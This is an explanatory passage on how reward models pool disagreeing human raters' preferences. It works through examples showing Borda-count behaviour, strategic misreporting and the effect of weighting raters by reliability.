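Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo compare two answers, X and Y, equally often, and together they choose X about 55% of the time. With β set to 1, the model gives X a reward 0.18 higher than Y's, although Y has the higher true total.

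The model can go wrong even when all the raters are equally consistent. Suppose each has a consistency of 1, one prefers X by 10, and three prefer Y by 1 each. X's total is higher by 7, but X wins only 45% of the comparisons, so the model gives Y the higher reward. A rater can't choose X more than 100% of the time, which limits how much one strong preference can raise X's share of wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that pooling people's preferences over more than two answers works like a voting rule called the Borda count. Each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it.

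The reason is fairly simple if raters compare every pair of answers equally often. The best-fitting rewards make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. An answer with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins. The model therefore ranks answers by how often they win. A rater who chooses by a fixed ranking gives an answer one win for every answer ranked below it.

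Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and another 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The model gives B the highest reward, though 60% of raters prefer A. A utilitarian might approve if the 60% like B almost as much as A and the other 40% strongly dislike A. But if the 60% care a great deal about the difference and the 40% hardly notice it, B is the wrong answer by the utilitarian's standard. The model can't distinguish these cases because its training data record only which answer wins each comparison.

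The result also depends on C, which hardly anyone wants. Without C in the data, A would beat B by 60 to 40. The 60 raters who prefer A could exploit this by pretending to prefer C to B. B would then fall to 80 points and C would rise to 100, so A would win with 120.

Finding out how reliable each rater is does not necessarily fix the pooled model. Horter and colleagues' method partly accounts for reliability by lowering β for comparisons that may be biased. But suppose a developer learns the true consistency of Ada, Ben and Cleo and puts it into a model that still has only one reward for each answer. The lead of X over Y then grows from 0.18 to about 0.63. The model assumes that all three are trying to report the same preference, so it relies more on Ada and treats much of the others' support for Y as noise.

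That would be sensible if the raters were judging which answer was factually correct. If they want different things, the developer should do the opposite and infer that Ben's and Cleo's preferences are stronger than their wavering choices suggest. So before correcting for error, the developer has to decide whether the raters disagree because some of them are mistaken or because they want different things.

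If X wins 60% of comparisons, every rater might pick X 60% of the time, or 60% of raters might always pick X while the rest always pick Y. A single answer from each rater can't separate these cases, but asking each rater the same question twice would help. Raters would give the same answer twice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) in the first case, and every time in the second.

Repeating the question wouldn't reveal that a rater always picks the more flattering answer. She would look perfectly reliable, and the pooled model would give her more influence than a rater who only occasionally falls for flattery.
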